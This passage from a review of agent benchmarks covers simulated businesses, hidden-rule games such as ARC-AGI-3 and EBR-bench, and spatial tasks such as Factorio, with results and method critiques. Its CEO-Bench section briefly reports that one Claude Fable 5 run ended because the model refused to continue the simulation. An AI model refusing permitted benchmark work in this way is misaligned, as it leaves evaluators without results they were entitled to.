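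Customers fall into 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a private budget and quality standards, drawn from the group's distribution. Chance also affects how many prospects arrive, how long a research project takes, how much it improves the product, and which customers leave for reasons unrelated to the company. Chen and colleagues gave each part of the simulator its own random-number generator, so for a given seed, market research always reveals the hidden groups in the same order, whatever else the agent does.

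Conditions change throughout the run. Customers' tastes drift, and the economy goes through a cycle that the agent learns about only from delayed reports. Competitors launch better products at irregular intervals, and each launch raises all customers' expectations. The size of the increase depends partly on the agent's own improvements. If the agent has improved its product by ten points for everyone, the next launch can raise expectations by two to five points in response. Competitors are slower to copy improvements aimed at one group of customers, so money spent on a single group can keep its value longer.

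The competitors react to the agent but never learn, so they still count as part of the environment. The market is non-stationary to the agent, though a designer who could see every hidden variable might call it stationary, because the rules behind the drift never change.

Chen and colleagues ran sixteen models three times each, all with the same seed and at maximum reasoning effort. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. These are the results for eleven of the models in the revision of July 2026:

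| Model | Bankruptcies | Final cash, best run | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | \$12,630,078 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | \$11,313,982 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | \$2,399,209 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | \$365,346 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | \$75,126 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | \$70,620 | 414 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 3 | \$64,459 | 471 |
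| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | \$43,598 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | \$33,260 | 401 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 of 3 | \$0 | 136 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | \$0 | 36 |

Only the top three models made a profit in their best run, and none of them matched the \$15.76 million made by a fixed strategy that used no language model. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but even in their best runs they lost between 63% and 96% of their starting money.

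GPT-5.6 Sol's results resemble those of the owner who stakes everything. It made \$11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt at around day 190 in the other two, for an average of about \$3.8 million. Since all three runs had the same seed, most of the difference probably comes from the model's choices. Even Fable 5, the best model, went bankrupt in one run, on day 385.

The July results replaced a very different set. In June, The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported that Claude Fable 5 had made \$47.15 million, Opus 4.8 \$27.8 million and GPT-5.5 \$21.3 million. One of Fable 5's runs had stopped because the model refused to continue, and in the other two Opus 4.8 had answered some requests in place of Fable 5. GPT-5.5's best result in July was \$33,260.

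Chen and colleagues don't explain the change. The fixed strategy made \$15.76 million in both versions, so the parts of the simulator it uses probably stayed the same. It never negotiates with large customers, offers discounts or posts on social media, so a correction to any of those would not have affected it. In June, GPT-5.5 had searched its past negotiations for customers' hidden preferences, so a change to either the negotiations or the harness could explain why its score fell so far. For now, the July figures are the ones to use. No one seems to have published runs with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or any later model.

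### What the better runs did differently

Claude Fable 5 made heavy losses early in its best run, with its cash falling to about \$626,000 by day 30 as it paid for advertising, product development and servers. Its cash later grew to \$12.6 million. An agent that took the falling balance as a sign of failure would have stopped investing, which is roughly what Claude Opus 4.7 did. In its notes, it repeatedly decided to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and it finished its best run with \$70,620.

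Chen and colleagues compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three weak models (Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20) on three measures, including how well they found good advertising channels. Each group of customers responds differently to each channel, and the agent has to work out the best one from its records of who signed up after which advertisement. Choosing at random would put 20% of a group's budget into the best channel. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 spent more than that on it and the weak models spent less, so the weak models would have done better to split their money evenly across the channels.

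Every week, the agent also had to forecast its cash balance four weeks ahead. Over the first four weeks of the simulation, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than the three weak models. At that stage, most of the change in cash comes from the agent's own spending, so the comparison mainly tests whether the agent can add up its bills and is weaker evidence of whether it understands its customers.

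The programs the stronger models wrote are better evidence of that. On day 231, Opus 4.8 grouped its subscribers by plan and by how early they had joined, then counted how many had cancelled when their payment was due. It found that 2.9% of the early joiners on plan B had cancelled, compared with all 10,613 of the late joiners on plan A. It used these rates to forecast the next week's income at about \$142,000. The agent couldn't see any customer's minimum quality, but it had found a practical way to estimate how many customers the product no longer satisfied.

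On day 469, with \$12.59 million in the bank, Fable 5 wrote a similar program to forecast its cash for the final weeks. Its central forecast was \$12.60 million, and it finished with \$12.63 million. The accuracy is less impressive because the balance changed so little.

The same program contains a contingency plan to move to a cheaper version of the product and cut operations spending to the minimum if only 40% of the customers due to renew in the coming week did so. To measure this kind of planning across models, Chen and colleagues counted how often the word "if" appeared in the models' notes. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used it more than the weak models. The count is crude, since an agent can write "if" without following the plan, and the examples from the notes are more convincing than the totals.

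The stronger models also aimed their spending more narrowly. Fable 5 put 88% of its development budget into improvements for particular groups of customers, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8, 25% for Qwen 3.7 Max and 11% for Grok 4.20. This should help because competitors copy such improvements more slowly.

None of these comparisons proves that a habit caused the profit. They set two of the best models against three of the worst, so almost anything that improves with general ability will look like a cause of success. The June version also measured how quickly an agent noticed a competitor's move, but the revision leaves this out.

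The three profitable models also used different strategies. Fable 5 kept a fairly small customer base, mostly from one group, into the final week. GPT-5.6 Sol grew fastest and had no customers left by day 420. Opus 4.8 built a large base early, lost all of it around the middle of the simulation, and then mostly held its cash. Letting customers go makes sense near the end, when there is no time left to earn back the cost of keeping them, but Opus 4.8 gave up the chance of any further income with many months still to run.

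### Difficult clients in YC-Bench

YC-Bench, the simulated start-up in which Claude Opus 4.6 averaged \$1.27 million, has deterministic rules, but it is hard because the agent doesn't know them. The agent manages employees with different skills and chooses which contracts to accept and who should work on them. The payroll grows over time, so a company that doesn't grow will eventually run out of money.

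Some clients are dishonest and make a job much larger after the agent accepts it. The agent can identify them only from its own record of jobs that went wrong. But the harness shows it only the last 20 turns, so the name of a dishonest client disappears unless the agent writes it in its notes. An agent that doesn't will accept the same client's next offer and lose money again. These losses aren't due to chance, though they may look like bad luck to the agent.

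He and colleagues ran each model with three seeds. GLM-5 came second with an average of \$1.21 million, and its runs cost one-eleventh as much as those of Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 also ended with more than \$1 million on average. These three models never went bankrupt, but others did, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Two other simulators from 2026, EcoGym and RetailBench, include other kinds of business. EcoGym simulates a vending business, a freelance career and an online platform. The platform's score is its number of daily users, which is as open-ended as a sum of money. No model was best at all three. RetailBench simulates a shop with random demand and changing outside conditions. It also tests a harness that separates long-term strategy from daily decisions. The harness made agents more stable, but their results still got much worse in harder versions of the shop.

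### The simulators compared

A model that runs one simulated business well may do poorly in another. Claude Fable 5 made about \$5,700 on Vending-Bench 2, less than Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.5, but finished ahead of all four on CEO-Bench. The other four ranked in nearly the same order on both benchmarks.

The scoring may be part of the explanation, since CEO-Bench ranks models by the best of three runs and Vending-Bench 2 by an average. The two businesses also call for different skills. On Vending-Bench 2, an agent that has found good suppliers and popular products can keep increasing its balance by repeating the same routine. In Fable 5's best CEO-Bench run, the balance rose and fell sharply for months while the agent tried out prices and products. Bargaining by email matters a great deal for the vending machine, while the software company depends more on analysing data.

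The dollar amounts are not comparable either. GPT-6 Astra multiplied its starting money by 31 and Claude Fable 5 by less than 13, but \$500 is very little capital for a vending machine that can bring in thousands of dollars a year.

| | Vending-Bench | Vending-Bench 2 | YC-Bench | CEO-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2,000 messages | One year, 3,000–6,000 messages | One year, hundreds of turns | 500 days in weekly rounds |
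| Source of randomness | Daily sales, suppliers' replies | Daily sales, suppliers, deliveries, complaints | None in the rules | Arrivals, cancellations, research, competitors |
| Hidden information | Demand for each product | Demand, suppliers' honesty | Which clients are dishonest | Satisfaction, budgets, best advertising channels, some customer groups |
| Changing conditions | Seasons and weather | Seasons, weather, suppliers closing | Growing payroll | Competitors, drifting tastes, economic cycle |
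| Starting money | \$500 | \$500 | \$200,000 | \$1 million |
| Best model result | \$2,218 net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (average) | \$15,515, GPT-6 Astra (average) | \$1.27 million, Claude Opus 4.6 (average) | \$12.63 million, Claude Fable 5 (best of three runs) |

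## Learning how an unfamiliar environment works

In CEO-Bench, an agent has to find out which advertising channels suit which customers, but its final balance doesn't show how much it learned during the run and how much it already knew. A model that has read thousands of business books may do well without learning anything new. Some benchmarks therefore hide the rules of an unfamiliar game, or give the agent time to practise before the test.

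### Sources of knowledge and the learning gain

There are four ways the owner of the drinks stand could know that heat raises sales. A language model has learned this from its training texts, many of which mention it. The prompt could include a manual that states it. The agent could run an experiment, such as keeping the price the same on hot and cool days and comparing sales. Or it could play the whole summer several times and keep notes on what worked.

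Experiments and repeated attempts overlap, but experiments only show how the environment responds to actions. Repeated attempts can also help an agent that already knows every rule, just as chess players keep improving for years after learning how the pieces move.

The learning gain is the score after practice minus the score without it:

$$G = \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{practice}}] - \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{no practice}}].$$

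Both scores must come from the same model, harness and test. An agent that completes 15 of 21 objectives after practising has gained nothing if it would have completed 15 without practice. An agent that improves from 4 to 10 has learned a lot, although its final score is lower. The gain can be negative if the agent writes down a false rule during practice and follows it in the test. A very good agent may show only a small gain because it has little room to improve.

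### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of turn-based games without instructions. At each step, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. It has to work out which shapes are objects, what the actions do and how to win. The rules are deterministic, and later levels combine each game's mechanics into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games with 183 levels in total, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use to test models, and 55 private games for a competition.

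The score depends on how many actions the agent uses. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent needs a larger number $a$, it earns $(h/a)^2$ of the credit. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones. A score of 1% could therefore come from an agent that solved almost nothing or from one that solved every level but took ten times as many actions as the baseline.

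According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games to set the baseline, which is the median number of actions among the players who completed a level. People can solve all the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%, because half of those who completed a level needed at least the median number of actions, and the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up.

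Frontier models scored under 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra raised the record to 62.7% with the standard harness. It reached 99.9% with a harness suited to OpenAI's models. The standard harness passes on only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the provider-specific one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that ARC Prize released on December 4.

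| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider-specific harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2026 | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Dec 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Dec 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The provider-specific scores no longer distinguish between the best models, but the standard scores still do. In the separate competition, where entries have to run offline, the winning team scored 72.56%.

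With the provider-specific harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The best models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

This is good evidence of learning within a game, because nobody tells the agent the rules and the test games are not public. It doesn't measure how much Astra learned, because no one ran the same games with the rules in the prompt. Comparing the two runs would show how many of Astra's actions went to finding the rules and how many to solving the puzzles. Knowledge of video games from training could also make some rules easier to guess.

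### Notes and programs as world models

The standard harness keeps visible notes, so ARC Prize could see part of what Astra had worked out. The model invented a compact notation for each game. In one game with adjustable coloured mechanisms, the note `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` listed three planned changes in order, with 8 and 10 standing for colours. Other notes recorded which point on the grid operated which control, or the turn number and the player's position, direction and load. Such notes let Astra plan its next moves without rediscovering what the controls did.

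Astra went further when it could run code in the PRO-LONG harness, which Fox and colleagues also used for NetHack. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added the combat rules and the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened.

Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema around the same idea. The model turns the grid into objects and variables, writes the game's rules as a program and checks the program against everything it has seen so far. It then uses the program to search for a plan, and revises the rules whenever the game does something unexpected. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games with the official harness and 95.35% with Schema. A mix of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 98.98%.

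These figures come from public games, which developers can study while they build a harness. Zeng and colleagues also used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the average. But the approach clearly works, and another agent has had the same success with it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists baseline1, which also writes and tests a program that encodes a game's rules, and which scored 99.0% on the public games in July for about \$400.

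Deterministic rules suit this method very well. A program $\hat{T}$ is acceptable only if it predicts every recorded step correctly:

$$\hat{T}(s_t, a_t) = s_{t+1} \quad \text{for all } t.$$

One wrong prediction is enough to reject it, so a single action can settle a question. In a stochastic game, even the true rules can't predict each outcome. The agent has to ask how probable the whole record would be under each set of rules,

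$$\prod_t \hat{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and it may need many observations before one set is clearly better than another. ARC Prize acknowledges this limit, describing the games as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and lacking the complexity of the real world.

Agents can also benefit from exploring before they attempt a task. In *MAP*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models explore an environment and write a "map" of its layout and rules before starting the task. They compared this with acting straight away and with mapping while acting, and gave every method the same total number of steps. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a small Qwen model succeeded on 31.8% of tasks when it acted straight away, 39.0% when it mapped while acting and 61.1% when it mapped first. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, gained less, with success rates of 96.6%, 97.2% and 99.6%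 respectively.

Part of this improvement comes from practice before the test, when the agent worked on separate training tasks, retried the ones it failed and wrote down general rules. In the paper's results on ARC-AGI-3, the models did better with mapping in 22 of 25 games, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they started from scores close to zero.

### Testing knowledge directly

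AutumnBench, described in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), tests what an agent has learned without relying on how well it plays. In the first of two phases, the agent interacts with a small grid world with no goal or score. In the second, it faces a task about that world, such as filling in a hidden part of a sequence, noticing when a rule has changed or planning a way to a given state. Since the agent doesn't know the task while it explores, it has to learn how the world works in general.

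Paid volunteers did better on AutumnBench than five reasoning models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Extra computation helped the models in only some of the benchmark's worlds. All five are much weaker than current models, and there seem to be no published AutumnBench results for the models that have since mastered ARC-AGI-3. New runs would be useful because some of the worlds involve chance.

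*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues) tests how well agents discover hidden rules over much longer runs. In the heaviest setting, an agent makes more than 400 tool calls on average. People again scored much higher than models, and simply scaling up the agents' runs didn't close the gap.

### Practice in MAPs

The practice mode in MAPs directly measures how much a model gains from learning. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues let each model practise for 100 game days on boards that were not in the test. The model wrote notes during practice, and the harness put them in the prompt for the test games. The table gives scores from the revised paper as a percentage of the human score.

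| Model | Easy, no practice | Easy, practice | Medium, no practice | Medium, practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.80 | 8.70 | 4.44 | 6.52 |
| Grok 4 | 2.82 | 1.37 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.28 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.82 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5, no manual | 2.90 | 5.95 | 3.52 | 0.77 |

With the manual, the learning gain was negative in eight of ten cases. The largest positive gain, GPT-5's 2.1 points on medium, was no bigger than its standard error over nine games. The evidence that practice did harm is somewhat stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 1.8 points on easy, more than twice the standard error, and GPT-5 without the manual lost 2.8 points on medium, about twice the standard error.

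The last row of the table shows why a benchmark has to specify what the agent knew beforehand. On easy difficulty, practice recovered about half of the performance GPT-5 lost without the manual. Practice added nothing when GPT-5 had the manual, since an agent can't gain much from discovering rules it has already read. The pattern reversed on medium difficulty, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues could not explain why, though they noticed that GPT-5 sold more of its rides and shops.

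The notes were mostly poor. Many repeated the manual or described one event too narrowly to be useful later. Others ignored chance, or credited the latest action with a change that came from the design of the whole park. For example, if attendance rises the day after the agent hires a clown, it might write that clowns attract guests, when a ride it built earlier brought them in. The few correct insights often concerned a late stage of the game that the model never reached.

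The models also had less practice than people. Players on the leaderboard usually reached their best results after five or six complete games, but the models' 100 days of practice were enough for only two easy games or one medium game. More practice might not have helped, because gains levelled off and then reversed when preliminary trials allowed more of it. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues blame this on notes that had become repetitive and contradictory. The paper gives only one practice cost per model and difficulty, so each result probably depends on a single set of notes.

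### Repeated play in EBR-bench

The research group Epoch AI built EBR-bench to measure improvement over many attempts at the same game, *Earthborne Rangers*. In this card-based board game, the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies, and because it needs very little spatial reasoning.

In the current test, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the agent plays the first five days of the game's story ten times. Each playthrough would take a person two to four hours. The first eight are for learning, and the score, out of 21 objectives, comes from the better of the last two. The agent has the full rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards, but has to discover for itself which objectives count. The harness compacts the agent's history several times in each playthrough,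 so the agent can keep specific knowledge only by writing it in its notes.

The first results appeared on July 1 in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an experienced player's 20 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but they had this advantage from the first playthrough, so it didn't come from practice.

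Their main weakness was fatigue. In this game, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula. With 24 cards in the deck, one of them used each round and $f$ more lost to fatigue, a day lasts

$$n = \frac{24}{1+f}$$

rounds. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets 15 rounds. Random play loses 3.5 and gets just over 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1, which left them fewer than 8 rounds, about half as many as the expert had for pursuing objectives.

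The models also tried few different decks, although a model may complete twice as many objectives with the best deck as with the worst. Counting only the main choices, there are 32 types of deck, and each model used one type in at least half of its practice games. Even the longest runs had only 24 practice games, too few to try every type, and sticking with one deck for a while is a sensible way to learn tactics. But some models used the same type in every game, so they couldn't find out whether another was better.

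Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. With it, they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives. Better notes would have helped, then, but the models still couldn't play well even with notes written for them. A later guide with step-by-step instructions had a larger effect.

The July finding was based on one to three runs per model. At the end of the month, Epoch AI increased this to at least ten and added a proper comparison without practice, in which the agent gets only two playthroughs and knows that both count. The learning gain is the score with practice minus the score without it. For the models of the time, it was either negative or too small to distinguish from zero.

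### The audit and the human study

Epoch AI paid an outside organisation, Generality Labs, to audit the benchmark in July. The auditors praised it as a game but thought that, as a test of learning, it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the set-up kept models from showing what they could do. They found that agents left contradictions in their notes and wrote down anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. They also found a bug in the game, which Epoch AI fixed in August.

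The auditors suggested runs without notes or compaction, to find out how much each contributes. Epoch AI considered this impractical and pointed to its two-playthrough comparison, which greatly reduces the use of both. That comparison measures how much practice helps, but not whether the help comes from the notes or from the summaries that compaction produces.

Epoch AI tried longer runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them because they cost a lot and made little difference. It chose not to make agents reorganise their notes at regular intervals or to warn them before compaction, because it considers managing notes and coping with compaction part of the ability it wants to measure. This is reasonable for predicting how agents behave with ordinary tools, but it means a low gain doesn't show that a model is unable to learn. Epoch AI accepts that a different design could produce larger gains.

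People did learn the game. Fifteen participants with varying experience played the same version through a text interface between July 15 and August 15. They earned \$30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus of 25% for reaching 10 objectives, which Epoch AI labelled "better than AI", and 50% for reaching 15. Two dropped out early. The best participant completed all 21 objectives.

The human participants' learning gains are not quite comparable with the models'. A person can't forget the game and play it again without practice, so Epoch AI subtracted the better of a participant's first two scores from the better of the last two. The participants knew that their first two attempts didn't count, so they might have taken them less seriously, although the transcripts showed no sign of this.

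### The banned card and the October gains

GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped in September, mostly because of a single card that lets a player avoid much of the usual trouble with fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card but had not exploited it fully. On September 22, Epoch AI removed the card from the game and all the reference material because it wanted to measure skill at the whole game, not whether a model could find "one weird trick".

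Discovering such a card is a legitimate result of exploration, and the best human player had used it too. It is unclear whether Astra learned the trick through practice, since it might have recognized the card's value the first time it read the description. Only a comparison with a run without practice could settle this, not the jump in the final score.

The human participants played before the ban, so the top human score was achieved with the help of a trick that models can no longer use. Even so, Epoch AI reports that since Astra's release, frontier models have done better on average than the median participant and have occasionally matched the best participant.

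By October, some models also had clear learning gains. Claude Opus 5.5, in one experimental setting, completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models gained between two and three. Five objectives are almost a quarter of the total, so the claim in the July report's title no longer holds for the best models.

The smaller gains are less certain. Epoch AI now uses five runs per condition for its larger experiments. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of two objectives, the standard error of a gain would be

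$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.3,$$

so a gain of two or three would be about twice the standard error and a gain of five almost four times. The five also come from a single setting, and the highest of several results usually owes something to luck.

Taking the better of two playthroughs can also make a gain look bigger than it is. For normally distributed scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the better of two averages $\mu + \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $\mu + 0.56\sigma$. If practice made an agent take more risks and raised $\sigma$ from one objective to three, its better-of-two score would rise by about 1.1 objectives even if its mean stayed the same, which is too little to explain a gain of five.

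### Chance, complex rules or poor notes

The results on ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench seem to contradict each other, because agents learned the puzzle games almost perfectly but improved little at the board game. Some of the contrast comes from comparing results from different dates. In July, when practice at the board game made no difference, the best verified ARC-AGI-3 score was below 8%. Astra then improved sharply on both benchmarks. But its ARC-AGI-3 score was nearly perfect with the provider-specific harness, while practice on EBR-bench still added at most five objectives in October.

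The benchmarks differ in at least three ways that could explain the rest.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | EBR-bench | MAPs with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | None | Shuffled cards | Guests' behaviour |
| Rules | Hidden and compact | In a long rulebook | In a manual, except in one experiment |
| Main thing to learn | Rules and goal | Good strategy | Good strategy |
| What the agent keeps | Notes, plus hidden reasoning with some harnesses | Notes and summaries | Notes |

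Chance makes learning from results harder. Suppose an agent uses its eight practice games to compare two decks, playing each four times, and scores have a standard deviation of two objectives. The standard error of the difference is then 1.4, so the agent could reliably detect only a difference of about three objectives or more. But it could also learn from what happens within a game. For example, a player who loses two cards a round to fatigue can see this on the first day, whatever the order of the cards.

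People also faced shuffled cards, and models do well at some other games of chance. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling at *Slay the Spire*, a card game with a lot of randomness, to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Chance alone therefore doesn't prevent current models from doing well. However, people have written a great deal about how to play *Slay the Spire*, so the models may have learned good strategies in training.

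The complexity of the rules better explains July's results, because the models remained far below the expert even with the strategy guide. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent that has found the rules can often search for a solution with a short program. In *Earthborne Rangers*, an agent can read all the rules on the first day and still not know which threats to deal with first. Similarly, in MAPs, GPT-5 read the manual's advice to build a variety of rides but kept building roller coasters.

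Memory also matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on the same ARC-AGI-3 games when the harness kept more than the model's notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. On EBR-bench, Epoch AI observed that more capable models wrote better notes and gained more from practice. But more capable models also play better and may choose better experiments, so their notes could reflect their ability more than they cause the gains.

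The evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because EBR-bench differs from ARC-AGI-3 in all three respects. Researchers could change one at a time. Using the same seed for every playthrough of *Earthborne Rangers* would remove most of the chance but keep the rules and the note-taking, though the agent might then memorise the order of the cards, as the Brute did in the Atari games. Making some actions in ARC-AGI-3 fail at random would add chance while keeping the rules simple. Giving Opus 5.5's notes to an older model, or an older model's notes to Opus 5.5, would show whether the notes or the model playing accounts for the five objectives. No one seems to have published any of these experiments.

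## Spatial reasoning

EBR-bench deliberately uses a board game with few spatial demands. In MAPs, by contrast, a player can buy the right ride at the right time but earn nothing from it because no path leads to it.

### Maps without pictures

A task requires spatial reasoning if the value of an action depends on position, distance, adjacency or routes. A task is spatial if moving things around, with everything else unchanged, changes the best plan. WebShop hardly passes this test, because moving the "buy" button changes where the agent clicks but not which product it should choose. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues nevertheless give it a "yes" for spatial reasoning.

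Spatial reasoning is different from the ability to read an image. An agent that reads a share price from a screenshot needs vision but no spatial reasoning. Using the map below requires spatial reasoning, even though the map is plain text.

```
C ~ A
. ~ .
. ~ .
. ~ .
B . .
```

The owner of a drinks stand can set up at A or B. C is a chip shop, and the middle column is mostly creek. People walk one tile at a time, up, down, left or right, and can't cross the creek. A hundred thirsty people leave the chip shop, and five of them give up with each step.

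| Site | Straight-line distance | Customers expected from it | Distance on foot | Customers who arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 4 | 80 | 4 | 80 |

An owner who measures in straight lines chooses A and gets 30 fewer customers than at B. Everyone who walks to A passes B on the way. One can find the true distances by marking C with a 0, the dry tiles next to it with a 1, the unmarked dry tiles next to those with a 2, and so on. This method, breadth-first search, takes about a dozen lines of code, so an agent's spatial ability can depend on whether its harness lets it run programs. GPT-6 Astra wrote a route-finding program for a maze game in ARC-AGI-3 as soon as it could.

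### Placing rides in MAPs

GPT-5 sometimes made the same mistake as the owner who chooses A. It grouped rides that were close in a straight line but far apart along the park's winding paths. To measure the effect of bad placement, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested three models that accept images (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL) under three conditions: with the usual text description of the park, with the text plus a picture of the park, and with the text plus a simple rule that replaced the coordinates the models chose. All the games were easy, so long-term planning mattered less.

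The rule starts with the four empty tiles closest to the entrance and the existing buildings. Among these, it favours tiles away from water for shops and tiles beside water for rides, because guests like rides there. It puts cash machines and other specialty shops where they have plenty of path around them, since guests use these only if they happen to pass. The model still decides what to build and when.

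With text alone, GPT-5 reached 8.80% of the human score, Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.28% and Qwen3-VL reached 0.36%. Adding the picture lowered all three scores, with Sonnet 4.5 falling to 1.28%. The rule raised all three scores. It also led to more compact parks, with more rides by the water and more shops at junctions, and GPT-5 no longer tended to put identical rides next to each other.

The evidence that pictures do harm is weak. Sonnet 4.5's one-point drop has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If pictures made no difference, all three models' scores would still fall by chance one time in eight. The text already gave the position of everything in the park, so the picture added no new facts. The experiment therefore suggests that the lack of a picture wasn't holding these models back, but it doesn't show how well they can read one.

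The result for the rule is more informative, because the models had the manual and still placed buildings worse than a few lines of code. But the rule may have helped by avoiding many blunders as well as by finding good sites, since it never picks an occupied tile and stays close to the entrance. A control that chose at random among empty, reachable tiles would separate these two effects. Stating the rule in the prompt would show whether the models lacked the criteria for a good site or couldn't apply them to coordinates.

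The experiment also does not show how much of the gap between models and people is due to spatial reasoning. The placement rule ignores how crowds move through the park, so expert placement would probably help more than the rule did. People also choose better things to build, which no placement rule can make up for.

### The Factorio Learning Environment

*Factorio* is a video game about building factories out of mines, furnaces, conveyor belts and hundreds of other parts. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) turns it into a benchmark in which the agent plays by writing Python programs. The agent has 10 commands for looking at the world and 13 for changing it, and after each program it sees the printed output and any error messages. A seed determines the map, and the game is deterministic from then on.

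In the "open-play" setting, the agent's objective is to "build the largest factory possible" in 5,000 steps. Its production score is the total value of everything it has made, and complicated products are worth more than their ingredients. In one small plastics factory, the raw materials alone would have scored 224, and the factory's output scored 352. Open-play has an open-ended objective. Unlike Vending-Bench, it requires spatial construction and does not involve chance.

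The "lab-play" setting consists of satisfaction tasks. The agent starts with all the parts it needs and has to build a factory that makes a certain product at a certain rate, usually 16 a minute. The factory then has to run untouched for 60 seconds of game time as a test. The original paper has 24 of these tasks, and the version Hopkins and colleagues published at NeurIPS has 33 bounded tasks across three settings.

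The project's page for a later release, also titled *Factorio Learning Environment*, describes a lab-play task in which the agent has to make iron gears. Each gear takes two iron plates, so making 16 gears a minute requires 32 plates a minute. A drill digs 30 pieces of ore a minute, so the agent needs two drills. An assembling machine can make 90 gears a minute, so one is enough. The agent got this arithmetic right, but storage chests it had placed earlier blocked the conveyor belt it tried to run from the furnaces to the assembling machine. It removed two of them and tried again, but failed because of another chest at the far end. The factory worked once the agent removed that chest too.

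In the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of six models and completed 7 of the 24 lab-play tasks. Even the best models struggled to coordinate more than six machines when a product had more than three ingredients. In open-play, Sonnet's median production score was 293,206, over five times Llama 3.3 70B's 54,998. But Sonnet reached only 28 milestones, such as building a part or researching a technology for the first time, compared with Llama's 26.

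The project tested newer models on lab-play in September 2025, with eight attempts at each task. For the first time, some models succeeded on tasks in the harder half, where a product can depend on more than a dozen ingredients. Anthropic's models did best, followed by those of OpenAI, Google and xAI. There seem to be no published results for models from 2026, and the 2025 results are a poor guide to what current models can build.

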